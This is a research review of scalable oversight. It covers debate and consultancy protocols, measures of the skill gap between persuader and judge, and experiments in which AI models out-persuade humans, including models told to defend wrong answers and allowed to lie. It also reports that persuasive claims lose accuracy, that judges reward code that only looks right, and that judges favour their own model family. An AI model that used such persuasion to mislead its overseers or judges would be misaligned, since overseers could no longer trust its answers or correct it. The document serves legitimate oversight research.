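# How the skill gap between persuader and judge affects the oversight of stronger AI systems

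## Judges, persuaders and the gap between them

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people, or weaker AI models, correctly judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. These methods are needed largely because of how language models are trained. People or other models rate a language model's answers, and its developers then adjust it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as better answers get higher ratings. When a model writes a program that its rater cannot follow, the rater may reward a program that only looks right, and the next version of the model will write more of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives nearly the same example in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, where judges cannot tell from reading code whether it will run.

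The difficulty continues after training. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman imagines asking a model for candidate drugs against a new disease. The model might combine the evidence better than any human could, but nobody could use its answer without some reason to trust it. The judge is the person or model that has to decide whether the answer is right but cannot work it out alone. A persuader is a person or model that tries to influence the judge's decision, whether or not the claim is true. How much more able than the judge can a persuader be before the judge's verdicts no longer depend on what is true?

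### Direct judging, consultancy and debate

A holiday question from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows how the main procedures differ. Suppose a traveller must choose between Alaska and Bali, and Bali is the better choice. In direct judging, the traveller has no adviser, thinks of warm weather and picks Bali. The choice is right, but partly by luck, because the traveller has forgotten about needing a passport.

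Consultancy adds one adviser, who argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. An adviser for Alaska says that the passport will not arrive in time. The traveller has never heard of expedited passports, so does not ask about them and switches to Alaska. Debate adds a second adviser, who argues for the other answer. The second adviser replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and the traveller switches back to Bali. The traveller could not have come up with that reply but can see that it meets the objection. Proponents of debate hope that this happens in general, because they expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie.

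To count a judge's mistakes, experimenters need questions with known answers. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) turned multiple-choice tests into questions with one right and one wrong option. In debate, two AI debaters defend opposite answers for three rounds, and a judge model reads the transcript and chooses. In consultancy, they run every question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores exactly 50%, however much the consultant knows. They concede that this makes consultancy an easy procedure to outperform.

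In the "open" version of consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it would itself give. A judge who always believes the adviser is then as accurate as the adviser and makes the same errors. In open debate, one debater chooses its answer and the other must argue against it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, remove that requirement, so no model has to defend a view it rejects. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic, a model that assesses another model's answer, tells the judge whether it agrees and why.

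Direct judging can mean either answering the question or checking an answer that someone else supplies. Checking is often easier than answering, so a judge's failure at one task is only limited evidence about how well the judge would do at the other.

### Three gaps that share a name

The wider the skill gap between persuader and judge, the less of an argument the judge can check. An opposing advocate can expose errors that the judge misses, depending on the skill gap between the two advocates. Irving and colleagues assume that the advocates are roughly equally skilled, since a much stronger advocate may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. This is easy to arrange with AI debaters, because the same model can play both sides.

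The skill gap between the judge and the persuaders varies independently of the gap between the persuaders themselves. If two equally skilled professional players of the board game Go argue before a novice, the novice is far less skilled than both. If a club player replaces one of the professionals, the persuaders are no longer equally skilled, but the gap between the novice and the remaining professional is unchanged.

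A third skill gap, between two bargainers, involves no judge. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 4,000 for a car and a buyer will pay no more than 5,000. These limits are called their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and the more skilled bargainer tends to get more of the 1,000 difference. The weaker bargainer can still refuse any price beyond their limit, but a judge lacks this protection because they have difficulty recognising a wrong answer.

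### Ability and information

Two parties have a capability gap when they can see the same material but differ in ability, and an information gap when they differ in what they can see. Much of the early evidence on debate comes from information gaps, because in 2018 few systems were better than people at anything worth debating. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters more information than the judge, as a substitute for greater ability. In their first experiment, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and a third program, the judge, saw only the pixels they revealed. Given six pixels picked at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns picking the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

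In later experiments, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a science fiction story but gave the judges only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters quoted. They describe such judges as lacking the necessary information but "otherwise as capable". A software tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

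Hiding the text from the judge is an imperfect stand-in for lower ability. Handing over the text closes an information gap at once, and Kenton and colleagues found that all their judge models, even the weakest, did best when they simply read the article themselves. A judge who has read every line of an argument and still cannot follow it has no further text to ask for. Verified quotations also supply facts that neither side can fake, whereas a judge weighing a chain of reasoning usually has no tool to certify each step. Bowman points out that the information gap also shrinks during a debate, because debaters quote more of the story with every turn. In a long enough debate, the judge could read the whole story and ignore the argument.

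The distinction also affects experimental results. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, debate generally beat direct judging when the judge could not see the article, but gave small or no gains when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues take this pattern across the literature to mean that some of debate's apparent benefit came from debaters fetching evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. Hiding text is still useful because it lets experimenters control exactly who knows what without needing a superhuman system, and because real experts often know things that their clients don't.

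Researchers can create a capability gap in several ways without hiding information from the judge. The simplest is to choose a weaker model as judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024, using older and smaller models to judge Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and held its visible reply to under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Removing reasoning does not necessarily weaken every judge. In the 2024 experiments, letting judges reason before their verdict made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they then paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

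Many real gaps involve both knowledge and skill. Bowman describes GPQA, a set of science questions written by people with PhD-level training. Specialists in other fields do poorly on these questions even after half an hour or more with a search engine. Nobody has hidden anything from these specialists, but they lack both the relevant facts and practice in using them.

### How to measure a gap

One measure of the skill gap is the difference between the persuader's and the judge's accuracy when each answers the same questions alone. Elasky and colleagues report solo scores for five pairs of models, on programming problems and on abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The last column of the table shows whether the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with debate than with consultancy.

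| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solo accuracy (stronger / judge) | Gap in points | Debate better than consultancy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 8.5 | Yes |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 8.7 | No |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | 13.2 | No |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 31.7 | Yes |
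| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 50.0 | Yes |

The top two rows are almost identical by this measure, but debate helped in only one of them. The successes differed from the failures in how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in how willing the judge was to check the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that solo accuracy can miss the skill that matters.

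Rank on public benchmarks is a broader and cruder measure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, and their judges included models ranked below it on general leaderboards. They reason that a general ranking covers more abilities, including persuasion, than any single test. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart two models are, and a lower-ranked model may already know the answers, so the team also asked every judge for an answer before the debate. On two-option questions about science and technology, human judges averaged 48.5%, which is about chance, while model judges left to their own views averaged 79.6%. The debater could therefore have led the average model judge by at most about 20 points on these questions. The exact gap is unknown because the team did not report the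 debater's own accuracy. They reasonably argue that a debater assigned a false statement has to argue well against what it knows, which a test of knowledge does not measure.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, measure skill by who beats whom. A player's expected share of wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − own)/400))

where "own" and "opponent" are the two ratings. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions with no deeper meaning. Between equals the exponent is 0, 10^0 is 1, and p is 1/2, or 50%. Against an opponent 100 points higher, 10^0.25 is about 1.78, and the weaker side wins 1/2.78 of the time, or 36%. At 200 points 10^0.5 is about 3.16 and the share falls to 24%. At 400 points the power of ten is 10 itself, and the weaker side wins one game in eleven, or 9%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against it by ten. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers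 work backwards from results: they run many matches and look for the ratings whose predicted win rates come closest to the observed ones.

An Elo gap can mean different things depending on who played whom. Khan and colleagues matched debaters against each other and gave the win to the one whose answer the judge chose, so a gap in their ratings is a difference in persuasiveness between debaters. They also rated each model separately on arguing for right answers and for wrong ones. The difference between those two ratings is the model's truth advantage, or how much better it does when arguing for the right answer.

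*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game in which the overseer is one of the players. Each model gets one rating as overseer and another as the system trying to defeat oversight, so the difference between the two players' ratings is the gap between judge and persuader. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They call these ratings an imperfect proxy that may partly reflect what people like. The Elo formula gives an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent a 9% chance of winning, but only if the ratings come from the contest itself. Engels and colleagues therefore fit a separate curve for each game to convert general ratings into ratings for that game.

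Ratings from debates also depend on the judge's preferences. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, lower than its general ability would suggest. They suspect that models give higher ratings to text from models in their own family.

The larger problem with all three measures is that people read them as measuring a single ability. Solving a problem, persuading someone of the answer, finding the flaw in another's answer and judging between two arguments are different skills, and a model may be much better at some than at others. The same is true of people. An amateur Go player can watch two professionals play and say which is probably better, without being able to assess a single move, while an expert in a subject may still be a poor judge of arguments about it. Calling a judge "weaker" therefore means little without specifying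 the skill.

### Where the question came from

When Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, the first concern they listed was the human judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debater arguing for the truth may be unable to change their minds. They expected that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability would limit what debate could settle, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

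In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked social scientists to help resolve that uncertainty. They describe debate as amplifying a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who drop a bias once someone points it out reach better answers than they could alone, but those who enjoy having the bias confirmed reward debaters for feeding it. Irving and Askell stress that a threshold between success and failure is only an intuition. The zone between the two could be very wide or vary by question.

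Language models could not yet hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in every role. Two experts, one of them lying, would debate before a lay judge. In their own informal trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix. For the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

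They also listed open questions, including how well untrained people judge, whether training improves them, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. AISI's current agenda takes several of its problems from that paper. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), including Irving, still call the cognitive and social properties of these human judgements "strikingly under-examined". They list the judge's limited expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

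## What a more skilled persuader gains over a single listener

A listener who talks with one persuader and hears no opposing argument is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Much of the research on how much the persuader's skill matters in this setting uses political opinions. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled people in four experiments, and registered their methods publicly before collecting any data. In all, 6,923 listeners took part in 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

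### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each listener rated how far they agreed with one of ten British policy stances, on scales from 0 to 100. A website then paired the listener at random with an AI or a human, who argued for the stance. Nobody told the listener which. The two took turns writing, usually for about 14 minutes, and the listener then rated the stance again. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

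People may change their ratings just because someone asks twice, or because a friendly chat puts them in an agreeable mood. To control for this, some listeners instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the number of points by which their listeners ended up more favourable to the stance than this control group.

The human persuaders came in five classes. The random laypeople came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants to a three-week persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten stances by vote, picking those they expected to argue best. Most of them later returned for coaching, and these coached debaters made up the fourth class.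 Their coaching tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in every class except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

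| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Stances a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

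The last two leads are not quite comparable, because the 4.6 uses the AI's average over three experiments and the 4.1 uses only its result in the second, which was above that average. When each lead is calculated within a single experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters falls from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. The debaters gained about one point from coaching, too little to distinguish from chance.

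Skill matters among people. Selection, experience, research and coaching roughly doubled the effect of a human persuader, from 4.7 points to 9.7. But individuals within a class differed little, and among the elite debaters the differences were too small to detect. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. The method pulls each person's estimate towards the average of their class, which could hide an exceptional persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three estimates were then statistically significantly above the AI's average, but chance alone would produce about 16.

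An average shift doesn't show how many people changed sides, since a listener who moves from 80 to 93 supported the stance all along. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among listeners who started out less favourable. It was 8.7 points for a listener at the 25th percentile of initial ratings and 3.7 points for one at the 75th. Supporters have less room to move up the scale, which may explain part of the difference. The result still raises a concern about judges, because only listeners who start out opposed can be persuaded to change sides.

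The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's lead over the canvassers extended from changing opinions to raising money. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control chat, while eighteen canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions over fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. That seems fair, although politeness is a less likely explanation for a 20 pence gift than for a higher survey rating.

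### What happens when the AI has to slow down

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to write replies of human length at human speed.

Delaying the replies was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

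target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already finished. Suppose E is 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words. If it averages 45 words over the remaining conversations, its final average will be 51. In practice, the slowed-down models averaged 55 words after a wait of 92 seconds.

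At that length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points, so its lead over the best human group depended on how much it could write and how fast. The restricted AI still matched the coached champions, so ordinary people would presumably still have lost to it.

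The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The website also slowed the humans down. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, it blocked copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared answers might do better without these limits.

### Skill as volume of claims

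Hackenburg and colleagues think that long replies persuade mainly through the number of checkable claims they contain, though seeming warm or thorough could also help. An automated system counted about 37 of these claims in an average conversation with the unrestricted AI and about 12 with the restricted one. Over 14 minutes, 37 claims come to about one every 23 seconds, and the listener also has to read the rest of the text and write back in that time.

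The researchers compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of human persuader or AI model. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups. On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 corresponds to the same gain as going from 20 to 40. The pattern held among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against the idea that length alone persuades people.

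The listeners' own ratings support this. When the AI had to be brief and slow, listeners rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower each. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only six or seven points.

There is little sign that human persuaders were choosing the wrong approach. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that led with facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

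The debaters' results fit the theory less well. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and only tied with them. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them better, which would be skill of a more traditional kind. The number of claims probably explains much of the gap between the unrestricted AI and people, but less of the difference between two persuaders who write at the same pace.

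It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about. Listeners might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The data can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters for oversight. Judges who weigh each claim can improve by checking more carefully, but if they go by the length of the list, they will side with whoever makes more claims, even when that side is wrong.

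### Model size, training and instructions

If persuasive skill grew steadily with model size, developers could predict the next model's skill from its size. The first large test suggested that this growth was nearly over. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write short messages on American political issues. The 25,982 participants read these messages, read human-written ones, or served as a control group. Each doubling of a model's size added slightly less than one point of persuasion, and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, already did about as well as the largest models of the time. Larger models' main advantage was writing coherently and staying on topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer had a clear effect. The best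 models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so larger ones seemed to have little left to gain.

That result was about single messages, which readers could not answer. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models hold conversations with almost 77,000 British adults. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Larger models were still more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size and to differ only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

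A model told to provide facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from political campaigning, framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

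The researchers also trained a second model to predict, from past conversations, how far a reply would change a listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's mind most. This added 2.3 points for the open models, and made a model of 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A small model that is weak at most other tasks can therefore still be very persuasive, which is a problem for measuring the gap between persuader and judge by general ability.

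Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found a similar pattern with an AI model as the listener. They tested different persuaders on the same listener, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. Stronger models moved the listener's stated position further, but training through trial and error made a persuader with only 3 billion parameters comparable to much larger ones. The skills it learned also worked on other listener models.

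### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, more claims often came with more false ones, though one doesn't require the other. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was more persuasive than the older version, but a smaller share of its claims were accurate, by about 12.5 percentage points. Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues counted 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

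The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims, not the reason that doing so persuades people. When told to make up information, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

This is only partly reassuring, because although a persuader apparently gains nothing by lying on purpose, it also loses little by being wrong. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and listeners hardly noticed which persuaders were making things up. A developer who trained a model to win over such listeners would be rewarding it for making more claims, whether or not they were accurate. The loss of accuracy is not inevitable, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more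 accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### Why a persuasion effect is not an error rate

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Fading matters a great deal for elections but less for oversight, because a judge usually gives a verdict as soon as the argument ends.

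The same goes for doubts about persuasion outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI is changing opinions in everyday life, and Linch gives real-world observations like this more weight than the experiments. One likely reason is that few people will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them, whereas a judge of AI systems is paid to do much the same thing.

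The restriction to text is a more serious limitation. In speech, an AI can't deliver 294 words in under a second, so it would probably lose much of its advantage from saying more. Rapport and reputation may also matter more face to face. The persuaders were also all strangers to their listeners, and people may trust a familiar doctor or colleague more than any stranger, human or AI.

Political opinions have no agreed right answer to check them against. A listener who moves 13 points towards a policy may have learned something true or been misled, and the ratings would be the same in either case. Even where there is a right answer, a large change in decisions doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. Bayesian persuasion, the theory that Cheng and You build on, shows why. In this theory, the persuader decides in advance what evidence the listener will see in each possible situation. The listener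 knows this rule and interprets the evidence correctly.

Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are sound, and a buyer will take any car that has at least an even chance of being sound. Without more information, each car has only a 30% chance, so the buyer takes none. The dealer then arranges an inspection that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 faulty ones. Half of the 60 cars that pass are sound, so the buyer takes all 60. The dealer sells 60 more cars without telling a lie. But the buyer makes 30 mistakes either way, refusing 30 sound cars without the inspection and buying 30 faulty ones with it.

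The buyer's average belief doesn't change either. The buyer now gives sixty cars a 50% chance of being sound and forty no chance, which still averages 30%. In the 2025 experiments, however, real listeners moved an average of 9.4 points towards whatever the AI was arguing for, across a politically balanced set of 707 stances. This suggests that people don't fully allow for hearing only one side, though the comparison is loose because opinions are not probabilities.

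Small shifts can also do more harm than large ones. A persuader who moves judges by three points could turn many correct verdicts into wrong ones if most judges only slightly favor the right answer, while a 13-point shift might change none if they strongly favor it. Researchers can tell which is the case only by using questions with known answers, like those in the consultancy experiments.

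## What makes a listener resist a stronger persuader

When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell whether a listener who changes their mind has corrected a mistake or made one, so they can study what protects listeners from a persuader who is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,563 conversations that examined four possible protections: knowledge, confidence, a willingness to think hard, and experience of the persuader's past errors.

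They wrote thirty difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. In one, a person in a canoe on a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water. Does the pool's level rise or fall? It falls, because a rock in the canoe displaces its weight in water, while a sunken rock displaces only its volume. Only 19% of the students in a preliminary study got this right.

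Participants answered all thirty questions and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor" and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology students and the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was instructed to defend an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the fourth, adults recruited online talked to either GPT-5 or another participant. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

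The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two, and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth and last conversation, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Participant's view of the last question | Feedback? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
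|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### Feedback protects, but only against a bad record

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied less on advisers who had been wrong. Without this feedback, an adviser who had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one who had been right four times.

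The third experiment is the hardest test, because participants started with the right answer and were on average 95% confident in it. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a mistake. With feedback, 21% of participants switched when the adviser had previously been unhelpful. Without feedback, 48% switched when the adviser had been unhelpful and 38% when the adviser had been helpful, a difference that could be due to chance.

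In the same experiment, 67% of participants who had seen the adviser proved right four times then followed its wrong advice on the question they were surest about. Feedback reduced reliance on an adviser with a bad record, but it made people more likely to be misled by one with a good record that then argued for something false.

Participants did not need to build up trust before they relied on the AI. When the helpful AI disagreed with the participant in the fourth experiment, it won 83% of first conversations and 90% of last ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained. A later comparison that accounted for how often the adviser was right did find some gain, from 74% to 90%.

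Even without feedback, listeners had clues that the AI was wrong. It made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer and in 7% of those in which it defended a right one. In the second experiment, participants resisted the unhelpful adviser more in the first four conversations, which covered answers they felt sure of. When participants disagreed with their adviser, the unhelpful one won 53% of the time and the helpful one won 83%. But they did not carry this resistance over to the last question. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep an answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable, though the experiments did not test this.

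In some earlier research, people did learn, without feedback, how good an adviser was. In one experiment, advisers estimated the dates of historical events, so people could recognize a bad adviser from an implausible guess, such as 1450 for the US constitution. A choice between two options reveals less about an adviser's quality, and an adviser who can talk may explain away an implausible answer.

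Knowing that an adviser is unreliable isn't always enough to make a listener resist it either. Participants in the first experiment rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% followed it on the last question. They also rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them as about equally likely explanations for its behavior.

This matters for oversight because a judge lacks feedback on questions beyond its ability. Someone has to know the right answer to give that feedback, and a judge who could get the answer promptly would have little need for an adviser. Real outcomes often arrive late, or have so many causes that nobody can trace a failure to the advice. An overseer can test a system on questions with known answers, but the results are useful only if the system is equally reliable on questions that nobody can check.

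### When the truth has an advantage

In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%, including conversations in which they and the adviser agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% and 50%. The human advisers were ordinary participants defending assigned answers, so they were much weaker opponents than the expert persuaders whom AI has beaten on political questions.

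A good record also did little to help the human advisers, possibly because their explanations weakened its effect. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

If listeners can detect falsehood at all, persuaders should succeed more often when they argue for the truth. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones. The AI succeeded 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones, a difference that was only borderline significant. The AI's gap was smaller than the human advisers' gap, but that could be due to chance.

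Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the AI's record could not explain the result. The AI succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the listener's confidence, from about one percentage point among participants who were 50% confident to about 17 among those who were 90% confident.

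Nearly all of that change came from people who started out right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success against them fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who started out wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence alone therefore gave limited protection. It probably helped most when it came from understanding the question, because those listeners could check the argument against what they knew.

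Few listeners were both confident and right, the combination that best protected them from persuasion. On these deliberately hard questions, participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of all initial answers met both conditions. A judge facing a much more capable system would presumably meet them even less often.

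Conversation also seems necessary for truth to have an advantage. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. In the first four rounds without feedback, these messages changed minds 25% of the time when true and 32% when false, so true messages had no advantage. An exchange of arguments gives a false position more chances to fail.

The AI models conceded in 8% of conversations in which they defended a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. For example, GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of conversations in which it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big on day five as on day ten. The correct answer is day nine. Excluding conversations with concessions reduced the overall truth advantage to just below statistical significance, but its link with confidence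 remained.

A more disciplined persuader might not give listeners this help. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed the questions that caused the most trouble. Khan and colleagues had also found that the truth advantage in consultancy weakened as debaters became more persuasive.

The human advantage may also have more to do with people being bad at defending what they believe is false than with the strength of the truth. When people argued against the answer they had originally given, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they defended their own original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. An AI model instructed to lie may not have the same weakness.

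### Careful thinking and expertise

Psychologists use a questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", a person's tendency to engage in effortful thinking. In the first three experiments, people who scored higher were harder to persuade. Each standard deviation increase in score lowered the adviser's success rate by 3.9 percentage points. This effect is modest compared with the 46-point gap between helpful and unhelpful advisers in the third experiment when participants had feedback.

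Participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly and with more confidence, but they were no harder to persuade. This suggests that some general familiarity with a subject offers little protection against a fluent argument about a particular problem. The participants were students rating themselves, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so a physicist assessing a claim in their own speciality might do much better.

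The experiments also demanded little effort from participants. Conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes, and none of the experiments paid participants for accuracy. A professional judge with more time and an incentive to be accurate might resist persuasion better, though they would also face harder questions.

### Are larger models harder to persuade?

If larger models resisted persuasion better, developers could protect an AI judge by making it larger. The evidence that they do is mixed, even among models from one family, where differences in design matter less.

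In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models up to four rounds of argument for wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured a model's resistance as the share of questions on which those arguments failed to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% with 7 billion parameters but only 32.5% with 72 billion. In the Llama family, the larger model resisted more, with a 70-billion model scoring 21.7% and a 3-billion model 3.5%.

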